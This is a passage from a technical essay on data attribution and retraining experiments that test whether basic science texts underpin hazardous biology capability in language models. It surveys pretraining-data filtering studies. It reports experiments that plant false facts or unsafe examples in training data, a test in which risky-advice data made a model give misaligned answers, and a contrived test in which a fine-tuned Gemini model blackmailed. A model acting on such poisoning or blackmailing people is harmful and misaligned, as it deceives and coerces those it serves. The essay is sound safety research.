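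*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing attribution methods, also includes tests that retrain a model after removing texts. One experiment used a small part of the data behind the TRAK experiment, with ten supporting texts per fact. For a 1-billion-parameter model, BM25 placed 78% of the supporting texts in its top 50, while LESS, a method that compares compressed gradients, placed 17%. Yet when the model was retrained without BM25's top ten texts, it still gave the correct answer 49% of the time, compared with 37% without LESS's top ten. BM25 was again better at finding supporting texts but worse at identifying the texts the model had learned from.

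In another experiment, the researchers planted false facts in half of the training examples about each of 20 entities, for example by replacing Canada with Australia. They tested on questions that the model consistently answered with the planted falsehood. For each attribution method, they removed the ten examples it ranked highest for each entity and retrained the model. An 8-billion-parameter model then gave the false answer to 1% of the questions when examples were ranked by the cosine between gradients, 27% with BM25 and 33% with gradient dot products.

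The methods' results differ widely, but false answers fell suspiciously far under all of them. Each entity had about 60 planted examples on average, and removing ten of them cut false answers from 100% to 33% or less under every method tried. Retraining alone may explain some of that fall. The published comparison includes neither a random removal nor a model retrained on the full data, so it ranks the methods without showing how much of the fall came from removing the examples. It also averages results over five rounds of questioning, which doesn't measure variation between training runs.

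DATE-LM's safety experiment has the same gap. The researchers mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations, removed the 30 that each method ranked highest, and retrained. On one set of toxic prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers 23% of the time when LESS was used to rank the examples, and 27% to 31% of the time when three other methods were used.

For hazardous biology itself, the closest case comes from Quirke and colleagues. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, whose developers had filtered hazardous text out of its pretraining data, on 130 million tokens. They then used MAGIC to score every token by its effect on the robust subset of WMDP biology. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on these hazard questions by 0.062, while retraining without a random 10% raised it by 0.003.

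The ratio of about 21 to 1 shows that MAGIC's scores can pick out training tokens that matter for a hazard benchmark, but the absolute effect is more modest. If the loss is the average negative log-probability of the right answer, a rise of 0.062 multiplies the typical probability by $e^{-0.062}$, or about 0.94. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 40% would now give it about 38%.

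This experiment also provides little evidence about textbooks. The fine-tuning data was 85% text from the forget set released with WMDP and 15% general data from the last stage of the model's pretraining, so most of the text available to rank was related to the hazard. Removing random tokens controls for the amount of text removed but not its subject, and the model had already learned ordinary biology before the experiment began.

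### Cheaper substitutes

Most developers can't do eighty-two pretraining runs with models of any interesting size, and the last few experiments made every removal either after pretraining or on small models. These shortcuts work well enough for tracing a fact or a bad habit, but they are much weaker for basic science, because a model may learn much of it early in pretraining.

In a **fine-tuning-only** test, the developer keeps one pretrained model and varies only the fine-tuning data between arms. This was valid for Park and colleagues' question because they kept only the facts that the model learned during fine-tuning. Nobody can apply that filter to cell biology, because any large pretrained model already knows it. In DATE-LM, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 85.5% of the factual test questions correctly without any training on the facts in question. Removing introductory chapters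 from the fine-tuning data would leave such knowledge almost unchanged. The arms would give similar results, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the skill doesn't depend on the basics.

**Repeating only the end of pretraining.** Jiao and colleagues use a version of this method to compare ways of choosing pretraining data. They continue training a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model for just 200 steps, about 100,000 examples, while the learning rate falls. They start from both an early checkpoint and a later one, because a model may benefit from different data at different stages. Even in this short run, textbook-like material that a classifier had rated as educational improved scores on easy school science questions more than random text did, by 2.1 points when training started from the early checkpoint and 1.5 points when it started from the later one. A developer could run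 the eight arms in such a final phase. But the checkpoint keeps whatever it learned earlier from the removed texts, so the test measures only what training on them in the final phase adds.

Instead of removing the ranked texts, the developer can train the finished model on them for one step and see whether the hazard score changes. Chang and colleagues introduced this check, called "tail-patch". Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues used it in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) to compare attribution methods on sentences written by a small model. One step on the 20 texts their own method ranked highest changed the probability of the sentence by 77% on average, compared with 9% for 20 random texts.

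They then checked the shortcut against full retraining on a corpus of literary texts, removing 20, 50 or 100 passages. Removing the passages their method chose did the most damage there too, but the check covered only four generated samples. On that small corpus, a single step on random texts changed the probability by about 43%, so the comparison with random texts is essential. Their measure also treats increases and decreases alike, so a developer who wants to know whether a text helps should keep the sign of the change.

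The deeper trouble is that a single update shares its main assumption with the influence score. If the step size is $\eta$, the new parameters are $\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$, and for a small step

$$f(\theta') - f(\theta) \approx -\eta\;\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

The right-hand side is the plain gradient dot product multiplied by $\eta$. So the update can reveal errors from compression or a bad curvature estimate, but like the dot product, it misses the influence of texts that taught knowledge the model has already mastered. Training the finished model on an introductory chapter once more may change almost nothing, even though that chapter, together with others like it, might have been indispensable in the first tenth of training.

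**Training small models from scratch** is the only shortcut in which the model never sees the removed text, and a small enough model lets the developer train it with 32 seeds. However, the test can only detect a loss if the model trained on the full corpus scores clearly above chance. If that model scores 26% on four-choice hazard questions, every arm will score about 25%, and the test will miss a real dependence on the basics because the model never learned enough to use them. A small model might also depend on introductory text for longer than a large one, or benefit less from it. Sindlinger and colleagues saw a shift of this kind for reflexives as the training data grew.

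A developer can guard against this by running the four arms of the interaction at two or three model sizes, all of which score clearly above chance when trained on the full corpus. If the interaction grows with size, a null result from the smallest model is weak evidence about the large one.

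## Why a retraining result can mislead

Retraining without the microbiology chapter can mislead the developer about why the chapter ranked highly, even when the training runs go as planned. The developer might wrongly conclude that the high rank was a scoring artifact if the hazard score stays at 60, or that the chapter is a prerequisite if the score falls.

### Ten chapters that can replace one another

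A model might score 60 with the basics and 45 without them, and its corpus might include ten chapters that teach the same basics, any one of which is enough. Removing up to nine of the chapters and retraining would leave the score at 60, while removing all ten would lower it by 15 points. Ten retraining tests that each removed a different chapter would therefore show no effect, even though the chapters together account for a quarter of the score. If the corpus started with none of the ten, adding any one of them would bring the score back to 60.

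Real texts overlap less neatly, but substitution can hide just as much. Take the earlier example of 1,000 texts that each have an independent 1% chance of teaching the model some basic idea:

| Share of the texts removed | Chance that the model still learns the idea |
|---|---|
| None | 99.996% |
| 25% | 99.95% |
| 50% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 99% | 10% |
| All | 0% |

A developer who deleted half the introductory texts on a topic would probably see no change and might decide the topic is irrelevant.

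*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) argues that the effect of a single training example may not be well defined when the data contains billions of them. A stable learning algorithm should produce almost the same model without any one example, so the difference is too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. By the earlier formula, each arm needs $8/0.01^2 = 80{,}000$ seeds for an effect of 0.01 points to equal two standard errors. The developer should therefore expect a null result for one chapter whether or not its subject is important. Ley and colleagues propose scoring groups of similar examples from the start, which also made attribution up to 10 to 50 times faster in their experiments.

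### Why scores for single documents don't add up

The standard way to score a group is to add up its members' influence scores. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that this can fail even in linear regression, where they can calculate every removal exactly. For $c$ identical copies of a data point,

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one copy}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-c\,h}.$$

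Here $h$ is the leverage of one copy, which measures how strongly the fitted line follows that point. The ratio is always greater than $c$. With ten copies and a leverage of 0.05, removing all ten has 19 times the effect of removing one, and with a leverage of 0.09 it has 91 times the effect. The ratio is this large because, when only one copy is removed, the other nine keep the line close to its original position.

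Removing the two training points with the largest individual effects sometimes changes a prediction less than removing only one of them. A developer who removes the top-ranked documents may therefore include some whose effects cancel. They may also miss a cluster of near-duplicates further down the ranking.

One remedy is to remove the top document, refit the model, score everything again and repeat. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, this method found more influential groups than a single ranking did, including for a small neural network. But it can still miss a cluster of copies, because each copy appears to have little influence until the others are removed. It also takes far too much compute for pretraining, since the model has to be refit after every removal.

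Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, instead correct the sum without refitting. Write $F$ for the model's loss on the hazard questions, $K$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $F$, and $s_i = H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta)$ for the estimated shift in the parameters if the developer removes document $i$. The estimated rise in loss from removing a set $S$ is

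$$\Delta F(S) \approx \sum_{i \in S} \nabla_\theta F^\top s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} s_i^\top K\, s_j.$$

The first sum is the usual group score. The second compares each document with itself and with every other document. Where the loss curves upwards, a pair increases the total if both documents shift the parameters in directions that affect the hazard questions similarly, and decreases it if they shift them in opposite directions.

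For $k$ near-identical documents, the first sum grows in proportion to $k$ and the second to $k^2$. Suppose each document contributes 0.01 to the first sum and $s_i^\top K s_j$ is 0.002 for every pair. The estimate is then 0.011 for one document and 0.2 for ten, nearly twice the 0.11 from adding ten separate estimates.

Heo and colleagues tested the correction on six combinations of dataset and small model. They built groups of similar examples, usually of 400, and retrained from scratch without each group. The ordinary sum predicted the results well for simple handwritten digits, but its correlation with them was near zero on the harder combinations. Adding the pairwise term improved the rank correlation in every case, by as much as 0.67.

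The researchers did not repeat this removal test on a language model, but they did use the method to choose 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The model averaged 57.3 across seven tasks when fine-tuned on the examples with the highest individual influence, 63.0 with random examples, and 66.9 with examples chosen using the pairwise term. The top examples in a ranking by individual influence can thus be so repetitive that random examples make better training data.

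The pairwise term would not capture the effect of the ten chapters, because removing any two of them also has no effect. The developer would see the effect only by removing all ten and retraining.

### A study in which removal rarely helped

Rosser and Lee's study shows how hard a null result can be to interpret. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model that had already gone through pretraining and a further stage of "mid-training" on mathematics, code, reasoning and instructions. They used about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the model's published fine-tuning data, and trained only a small set of added parameters to save money.

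They chose seven behaviours that seemed to arise during fine-tuning:

- using bold and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with EK-FAC, with a probe, with methods that compare activations, and with an LLM judge (a second language model that read and scored every example). They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with retraining after removing the same number of examples at random.

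Only refusal clearly responded to targeted removal. The result for telling users their feelings are valid is especially odd, because only about 0.2% of the examples combine "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern". Removing 10% of the examples, about fifty times as many, did not make the model say this any less. For both-sides framing, the researchers also removed increasing numbers of examples from the judge's ranking, and the behaviour declined no faster than when they removed examples at random.

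The researchers then fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone. Most of the behaviours still appeared, though bold formatting and validating feelings were less prominent. Refusal did not increase at all. When they added the top 25% of examples for refusal to the coding data, the model began to refuse again. Removing examples and adding them back therefore both suggest the same cause for refusal.

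To check that their methods could work, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They removed 6,000 examples by each method and retrained:

| How they chose the removed examples | Risky-advice examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
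| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge and the probe passed this test, but EK-FAC barely did. Each figure comes from 800 answers, so the 1.8-point gap between EK-FAC and random removal is only about one standard error, and that doesn't include variation between training runs. EK-FAC's failure on the seven behaviours is therefore weak evidence that no influential examples existed, since it may have missed them.

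The test was also easier than the main experiment because half of the data was bad, the bad data came from one distinctive source, and the researchers removed as many examples as there were bad ones. The judge's instructions may also have helped. They were to look for deference and uncritical compliance whatever the behaviour, which probably suits bad financial advice better than bold text.

### Why the behaviours survived

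Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through weak signals spread over nearly all the examples, so no particular 25% of them matters much. Or the model may already have the behaviours before fine-tuning, as part of an assistant persona that almost any chat data brings out.

They lean towards the second explanation for this model, because its mid-training already included data much like the fine-tuning set. Making the mid-trained model start its reasoning with "Okay," was enough to bring it closer to the fine-tuned model on most behaviours. They also repeated part of the experiment from a checkpoint before mid-training, with four times as much fine-tuning. Removal then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, as expected if mid-training had supplied some of the behaviour. However, the models that showed less of a behaviour were often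 worse assistants in general, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from damage to the model.

Validating feelings remains hard to explain. In another of their tests, fine-tuning appeared to have taught both this behavior and refusal, yet removing examples from the main fine-tuning set did not reduce validation.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) describes a similar problem in Gemini 3 Flash after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example answers. The researchers trained the model on a newer Gemini model's answers to 10,000 prompts. Afterwards, Gemini 3 Flash often expressed doubt that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date had almost no effect. Keeping those prompts but replacing their answers with ones from a different model family removed the behaviour. The researchers found the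 same pattern for blackmail in a contrived test, using 540 prompts that involved role-play.

So the dropped examples did matter, but the remaining Gemini answers could produce the behaviour without them. Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that attribution is poorly suited to behaviours that any large enough part of the data can produce, because it usually estimates the effect of removing only a small part.

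Readers of Rosser and Lee's post also raised objections. One objection was that a study of fine-tuning can't support a general claim about data filtering, which for many people means filtering pretraining data. Another concerned an experiment in which Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from training documents and found that the model used bold just as often. A reader who tried a quick replication reported that stripping the markers from the right examples did help, but warned that the replication might have subtle errors.

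Removing data can also work in fine-tuning. In Xiao and Aranguri's experiment, removing the 30,000 pairs that a probe ranked highest reduced harmful responses more than removing those that a gradient method or an LLM judge ranked highest. Harmful responses and refusals both concern how a model handles harmful requests, which is narrower than tone or layout.

Training on code can bring out a persona that a model already has, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, models pretrained on filtered data remained noticeably worse at the WMDP biology questions even after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of papers about biological risks. If the models had still had the knowledge after filtering and merely failed to show it, that much relevant text should have brought it out.

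This makes the fine-tuning results a poor guide to specialised hazardous text, which may appear in only a few documents. They may be a better guide to introductory biology, which is spread across thousands of documents, much as an assistant's tone is spread across its training examples. None of these studies tested that comparison.

### Other reasons for a fall in the hazard score

A fall in the hazard score is easier to detect than substitution, but it has several possible causes besides a missing prerequisite.

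A retrained model may score lower on one behaviour because it has become worse at everything. In one run by Rosser and Lee, removing the examples that the probe ranked highest for ethical frameworks sharply reduced that behaviour. But the fine-tuning had failed to turn the model into an assistant, and its scores on all the other behaviours were also like those of the mid-trained model. If they had measured only ethical frameworks, they would have credited the probe for the drop.

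The score on an unrelated ability and the random-removal arm reveal most failures of this kind, but neither fully tests whether textbooks are unusually good training text. To test this, the developer can remove an equal amount of textbook material on a distant subject, such as economics. If the hazard score falls as much as it did without the biology textbooks, the drop came mostly from losing clear explanations in general rather than biology content.

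Deleting the ranked texts also changes the mix of topics. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, show how much the mix can matter when researchers train only on the top of a ranking. They trained an image classifier on 1% of a set of small photographs. The classifier was right 30.8% of the time when the photographs were selected at random, 23.2% when they were selected using EK-FAC and 15.7% when they were selected using TRAK. Much of the loss came from an uneven mix of classes, and the results improved substantially when the researchers selected the same number of photographs from each class.

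Removing a small part of a corpus is much less extreme, but the ranked set could still contain most of the bacteriology and hardly any of the botany. The developer can detect this imbalance with the matched control only by matching texts on narrow topics, such as bacterial growth, not just by subject. The developer can also replace the ranked texts with unused texts on the same narrow topics. If the score recovers, it depends on the topics covered rather than on these particular texts.

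Losing the chapters' review questions could lower the score by itself. Suppose a model can answer 40% of the hazard questions and picks at random from four options on the rest, for a score of $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 55\%$. After the removal, its biology knowledge is unchanged, but on one question in ten it fails to match its answer to the right letter and picks at random. Its score falls to $0.9 \times 55\% + 0.1 \times 25\% = 52\%$. That 3-point loss is as large as the entire effect of the ranked texts in the earlier worked example.

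To detect this, the developer can add an arm that removes the review questions but keeps the prose. An easier check is a harmless multiple-choice test on an unrelated subject, where scores should drop by a similar amount if the problem is the format.

Finally, the fall in score may be due to chance. With one run per arm and a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, there is about a 29% chance that at least one of the seven removal arms will score 2 or more points below the full-corpus arm even if no removal has an effect. All seven comparisons share the same full-corpus run, so if that run scores high by chance, every removal will appear to lower the score. The developer should therefore repeat the full-corpus arm first and decide in advance which comparisons count.

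If the drop in the hazard score survives all these checks, the introductory texts contribute to that score. The developer still needs the arms trained without hazardous text to tell whether the texts are a prerequisite or their ranking is an artifact of the query.

### When to widen the removed set

After a null result, the developer should first check the model's score on harmless questions about the removed material. If that score hasn't fallen either, they should remove near-copies of the chapter, then every text on the topic, then all introductory texts in the subject, stopping once the score clearly falls. If the hazard score still holds steady at that point, the skill probably doesn't need the topic, at least in a model of this size with this much hazardous text.

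Splitting the topic can show whether substitution was responsible for the earlier null results. The developer divides the texts at random into two halves and trains one model without the first half, one without the second and one without either. Suppose removing both halves lowers the score by 15 points. If removing either half alone barely lowers it, the halves substitute for each other. If removing each half alone lowers it by about 7 or 8 points, their effects roughly add up. If one half accounts for nearly all of the drop, it probably contains something unusual, and the developer can split it again.

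Widening the removal works only if the developer can find the texts. In the example with 1,000 texts, a topic filter that catches 90% of them still leaves the model with a 63% chance of learning the idea. If the ordinary score barely moves after the widest removal the developer can manage, the experiment can't show whether the hazardous skill depends on the topic, even with extra seeds.

The number of runs limits how small a difference retraining can detect. With a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, eight seeds per arm can't reliably detect true differences below about 1 point, and three seeds can't reliably detect those below about 1.6 points. With either number of seeds, a developer can test the effect of a whole topic but can't realistically measure the effect of one chapter. If any one of ten chapters is enough, more runs won't identify which chapter is necessary, because no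 single chapter is.

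## What large filtering experiments show about basic science and hazardous capability

Several research groups trying to make models safer have pretrained them without hazardous text, or without a harmless subject that stands in for it. Their results are also relevant to the microbiology chapter, because the groups tried to keep ordinary science in the training data.

Training a model on basic science but no hazardous text tests whether the basics are sufficient to answer the hazard questions. If the model still does well, they are sufficient, and the chapter's high rank may well be a query artifact. If its score drops sharply, the basics aren't sufficient, but a model may still need them to learn from hazardous text. To test whether they are necessary, researchers would have to remove the basic science and keep the hazardous text.

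Removing hazardous text can also show more clearly that general biology is insufficient for hazardous capability than that it is sufficient. If a model does well on general biology questions but no better than chance on hazard questions, the biology it learned wasn't enough to answer them. If it scores above chance on the hazard questions, the biology may be responsible, but so may hazardous documents that the filter missed or cues in the answer options.

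### Hazard scores without the hazardous text

The models in *Deep Ignorance* have 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final phase with more instructive and specialised text. To filter the training data, the researchers compiled a list of terms from 24,453 papers that the makers of WMDP had collected as hazard-related. Documents containing at least two of these terms could then go to a classifier trained to distinguish such papers from general biology and other ordinary text. In the strongest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every document the term list flagged, which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of final-phase documents. For the filtered models, the researchers repeated a little of the remaining text so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

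The table gives accuracy in percent on the robust WMDP subset, on the cloze version, and on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 57 subjects:

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in the final phase | Robust subset | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Term list | Term list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Term list | List and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |
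| List and classifier | Term list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 |

Guessing would give about 25% on all three. In the cloze version, filtering removed nearly all of the 11-point margin over guessing. On the robust subset, it cut an 18-point margin to between 9 and 12 points. Some of that remaining margin may come from cues that have little to do with biology, because the robust subset leaves out only the questions that three particular models could guess from the answer options.

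If introductory biology were enough to answer the cloze questions, the filtered models should have scored above chance, and they barely did. So if the chapter raises an unfiltered model's cloze score, it probably does so in combination with text that the filter removed, as a prerequisite would. This inference assumes that the filtered models kept their basic biology and that accuracy is a sensitive enough measure. Accuracy can miss a modest rise in the probability of the right answer, which is what an influence score usually tracks.

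The MMLU average is a poor check on basic biology knowledge. If accuracy fell by 10 points in two of 57 equally weighted subjects, the average would fall by only 0.35 points. The separate test on high-school and college biology is a better check. The researchers describe the loss in general capabilities as minor.

Two further tests support this conclusion. Extra training on general text, in this case encyclopedia articles, did not raise the filtered models' hazard scores. But when the researchers put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well, so they had evidently kept the ability to use specialist text they were given. That ability may be just reading skill, because the researchers had asked for questions that a layperson could easily answer from the abstract.

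Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. They trained models in pairs, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of examples. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. The margin over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% relative reduction they report. They counted chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, the rest of MMLU, mathematics, code and prose as benign abilities, and none of these dropped significantly at the filtering threshold they chose.

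Two-thirds of the margin above chance remained after filtering, but not all of that should be credited to basic science. The unfiltered model scored close to chance, so its score could not fall far, and cues in the answer options may account for part of the remaining margin. Chen and colleagues also chose a threshold that preserved the benign abilities, and such a threshold may let some hazardous documents through. They don't report what share of the data they removed.

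### Where the filters draw the line

The strongest filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which uses only a list of terms, might remove an introductory microbiology chapter. The list includes "pathogen", and a chapter on bacteria could easily contain that and one other listed term, which is enough for removal. The filtered training data may therefore lack some basic science as well as the hazardous text, so the models trained on it are not a clean test of whether basic science is sufficient for hazardous capability.

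The classifier returned many of the flagged documents. In the final phase, for example, it reduced the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. A rough comparison of the models with and without it suggests that this borderline biology adds very little once most of the hazard-related text is gone. With the classifier in both phases, the model scored 35.3% instead of 35.4% on the robust subset and 25.7% instead of 24.4% on the cloze version. The limited number of questions alone gives these scores sampling errors of about 1.6 and 1.3 points.

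In the earlier worked example, introductory text added 2 points to the hazard score without the hazardous text and 15 points with it. Comparing the two filters estimates only the first number. A small value counts against the query-artifact explanation, but the borderline biology could still be either a prerequisite or irrelevant.

It is hard to judge how many textbooks the classifier returned. It rejected any document to which it gave more than about a 1% probability of being hazard-related. Its training examples of benign biology were also largely research papers, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, and textbook chapters read quite differently. The researchers released another model with a looser threshold of 50%, which lost only 0.94% of its pretraining documents. It probably kept far more introductory microbiology, but that model is not in the paper's table comparing the filters.

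The filter was also unusually well matched to the test, because some of the papers behind its term list and classifier were used to write the WMDP questions. A filter built without knowledge of the benchmark might lower the score less, and more of the hazard score would then seem to come from basic science.

Chen and colleagues tested several classifiers on documents written by a language model. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what to flag. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hazardous text a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.96, compared with 0.94 for a much smaller fine-tuned model. The small model lowered the hazard score when used alone, but combining the two in a two-step filter raised it slightly.

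They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they had tested the classifiers on. They didn't test another possibility, that some of the text contributing to the hazard score doesn't look hazardous, so a classifier that is better at recognising hazards leaves it in. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* concedes more generally that some text influences an unwanted capability without containing any of the unwanted knowledge. Its researchers trained their classifiers to find text that contains the knowledge, although they would like to remove text that improves the capability.

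An influence ranking is meant to find that kind of text. Both groups mention attribution as a possible way to choose documents in future, but neither used it.

### Biology without medicine

Models need to be fairly large before they have measurable hazardous capabilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* therefore uses medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous subject and biology as the related science that filtering should preserve. This pairing suits the prerequisite question because people usually learn some biology before medicine.

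The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They either deleted whole documents that a classifier had marked as medical or hid only the medical tokens within documents. They measured the damage as the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, an unfiltered model matched the model trained with document filtering using about 1/30 of its compute, and matched the one trained with hidden tokens using less than 1/7,000.

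The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but they got only slightly worse at biology and not noticeably worse at unrelated subjects. So for models of this size, biology knowledge was not enough to pass a medical exam. This isn't very surprising, since these exams require many specific facts about drugs and diseases that a biology text wouldn't need to cover.

A simple classifier trained on the filtered models' internal activations could still separate medical tokens from others almost as well as one trained on an unfiltered model's activations, but it struggled to tell text on neurology from text on infectious disease. The researchers think the filtered models' activations may mainly reflect whether a kind of token appeared in training. So a model may be able to distinguish a specialist subject from other text without having learned its contents.

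To measure the harm to biology knowledge, the researchers trained 521-million-parameter models on data from which they had removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing individual tokens harmed biology knowledge less than removing whole documents. Some of the harm from document filtering must therefore have come from deleting biology text that was in the same documents as medical text.

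Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used a similar setup and give exact figures. They ranked documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, up to 20% of all tokens. The table shows how much this raised the models' loss on the correct answers to test questions, compared with no filtering:

| Parameters | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +0.03 |
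| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |

The filtering harmed biology roughly a quarter to a third as much as medicine and barely affected other subjects. The 20% cut probably also removed a good deal of biology text, and medical text may itself teach biology. Either would explain the loss in biology. The loss shows that removing specialist text can harm knowledge of the basic science, but not whether removing basic science text would harm specialist knowledge.

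Glarou and Jaggi's own method goes further than filtering by adjusting the model at regular intervals during pretraining to make it worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. In their largest model, this raised the loss on medicine by 4.09, compared with 1.27 for filtering alone, but raised the loss on biology by only 0.59, compared with 0.44. A model of that size can evidently lose much more of its medical performance with little further harm to its performance on biology. Recovering the lost medical performance through further training was also about 20 times slower than after filtering alone.

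In the smallest model, the same method raised the loss on biology by 1.01, so the two subjects seem harder to separate there. But the comparison between sizes isn't quite fair, because Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for the largest model.

### Removing the relatives as well

None of these studies deliberately removed the related science, but a recent study of protein models did in some of its training runs. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) trained models on proteins written as strings of amino acids. Such a model learns by predicting hidden amino acids, much as a language model predicts words. The study treated viral proteins as the target and all other proteins as benign.

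The researchers used about 49.5 million protein sequences and removed four sets of them, each containing the one before:

| Tier | What the researchers removed | Sequences | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Proteins of viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| 2 | Proteins of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
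| 0 | All viral proteins and their close relatives among other proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The relatives are non-viral proteins whose sequences resemble those of viral proteins. They are analogous to the microbiology chapter because they overlap with what the model must learn about viruses. Both tiers exclude all viral proteins, but tier 1 keeps the relatives and tier 0 removes them, so comparing the two shows what the relatives contribute.

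First, the effect of removing only the viral proteins. At 3 billion parameters, the tier 1 model was clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The measure is the rank correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory results, and it fell by 0.124 on average over 31 sets of measurements. Most of the fall came from a single family of viruses. On non-viral proteins, the loss in predicting hidden amino acids stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.)

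Training on non-viral proteins still improved the models' performance on viral ones. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196. In the tier 1 models, which were trained without viral proteins, it rose by 0.071, or about 36% as much, with a wide uncertainty range of 13% to 60%.

The next table shows how much each removal raised the loss on 5,161 held-out viral proteins, in nats:

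| Parameters | Removing viral proteins (tier 1) | Removing relatives too (tier 0 minus tier 1) | Relatives' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | Not clearly above zero |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | Not clearly above zero |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.0121 | 14% |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.0362 | 22% |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.0855 | 33% |

At the largest size, removing the viral proteins lowered the typical probability of the right amino acid by 16%, and also removing the benign relatives lowered it by another 8%. Benign relatives can therefore support performance on the target, at least when the target data is absent. Each relative contributed less than each viral protein on average, since removing the relatives had half the effect even though there were more than four times as many of them.

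The relatives' contribution grew with model size, from undetectable in the two smallest models to a third of the total in the largest. If Maiwald and colleagues had stopped at 35 million parameters, they would have concluded that the relatives didn't matter. Testing the microbiology chapter on small language models could lead to the same mistake.

On a separate set of held-out proteins, the gap between the two filtered 650-million-parameter models also grew during training, from 0.020 nats after 25,000 steps to 0.040 nats after 150,000. If relatives had only helped the model get started, the gap should have shrunk or levelled off early. However, the models had no viral proteins to learn from and had to keep relying on relatives, so the effect of basic text might be different where specialist text is available.

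How much the relatives matter depends on the task as well. One task is to predict which distant parts of a protein chain touch when the protein folds. At 650 million parameters, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered precision on viral proteins by 1.70 percentage points, and removing their relatives too brought the total drop to 3.60 points. Removing the relatives therefore accounted for more than half of the drop on this task, compared with 22% for predicting hidden amino acids. This may be because related proteins tend to fold alike even when their sequences have diverged.

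The mutation results show a similar difference between tasks. At the two largest sizes, filtering harmed predictions of how well a viral protein functions more than predictions of how stable it is. Maiwald and colleagues take this as a sign that some kinds of knowledge carry over from non-viral proteins more easily than others, although they had only six sets of stability measurements for viral proteins.

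However, training on some viral families didn't guarantee good predictions for related ones. When the researchers removed only certain families from the training data, the models got worse mainly at predicting proteins from those families. The models seem to have needed examples from a family, or from its close relatives, to predict its proteins well.

### How far the protein results carry over

The comparison between tiers 0 and 1 has no matched control. Tier 0 removes about 1.9 million more sequences than tier 1, but no model was trained with the same number of unrelated proteins removed instead. A general shortage of data probably does not explain the difference between the tiers, since performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed. A control could still show whether removing any 1.9 million proteins of similar length from the same organisms would have had as large an effect.

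Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so their statistical tests cover variation between test proteins but not between training runs. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, given the steady rise with model size, but the exact shares could differ if the models were retrained.

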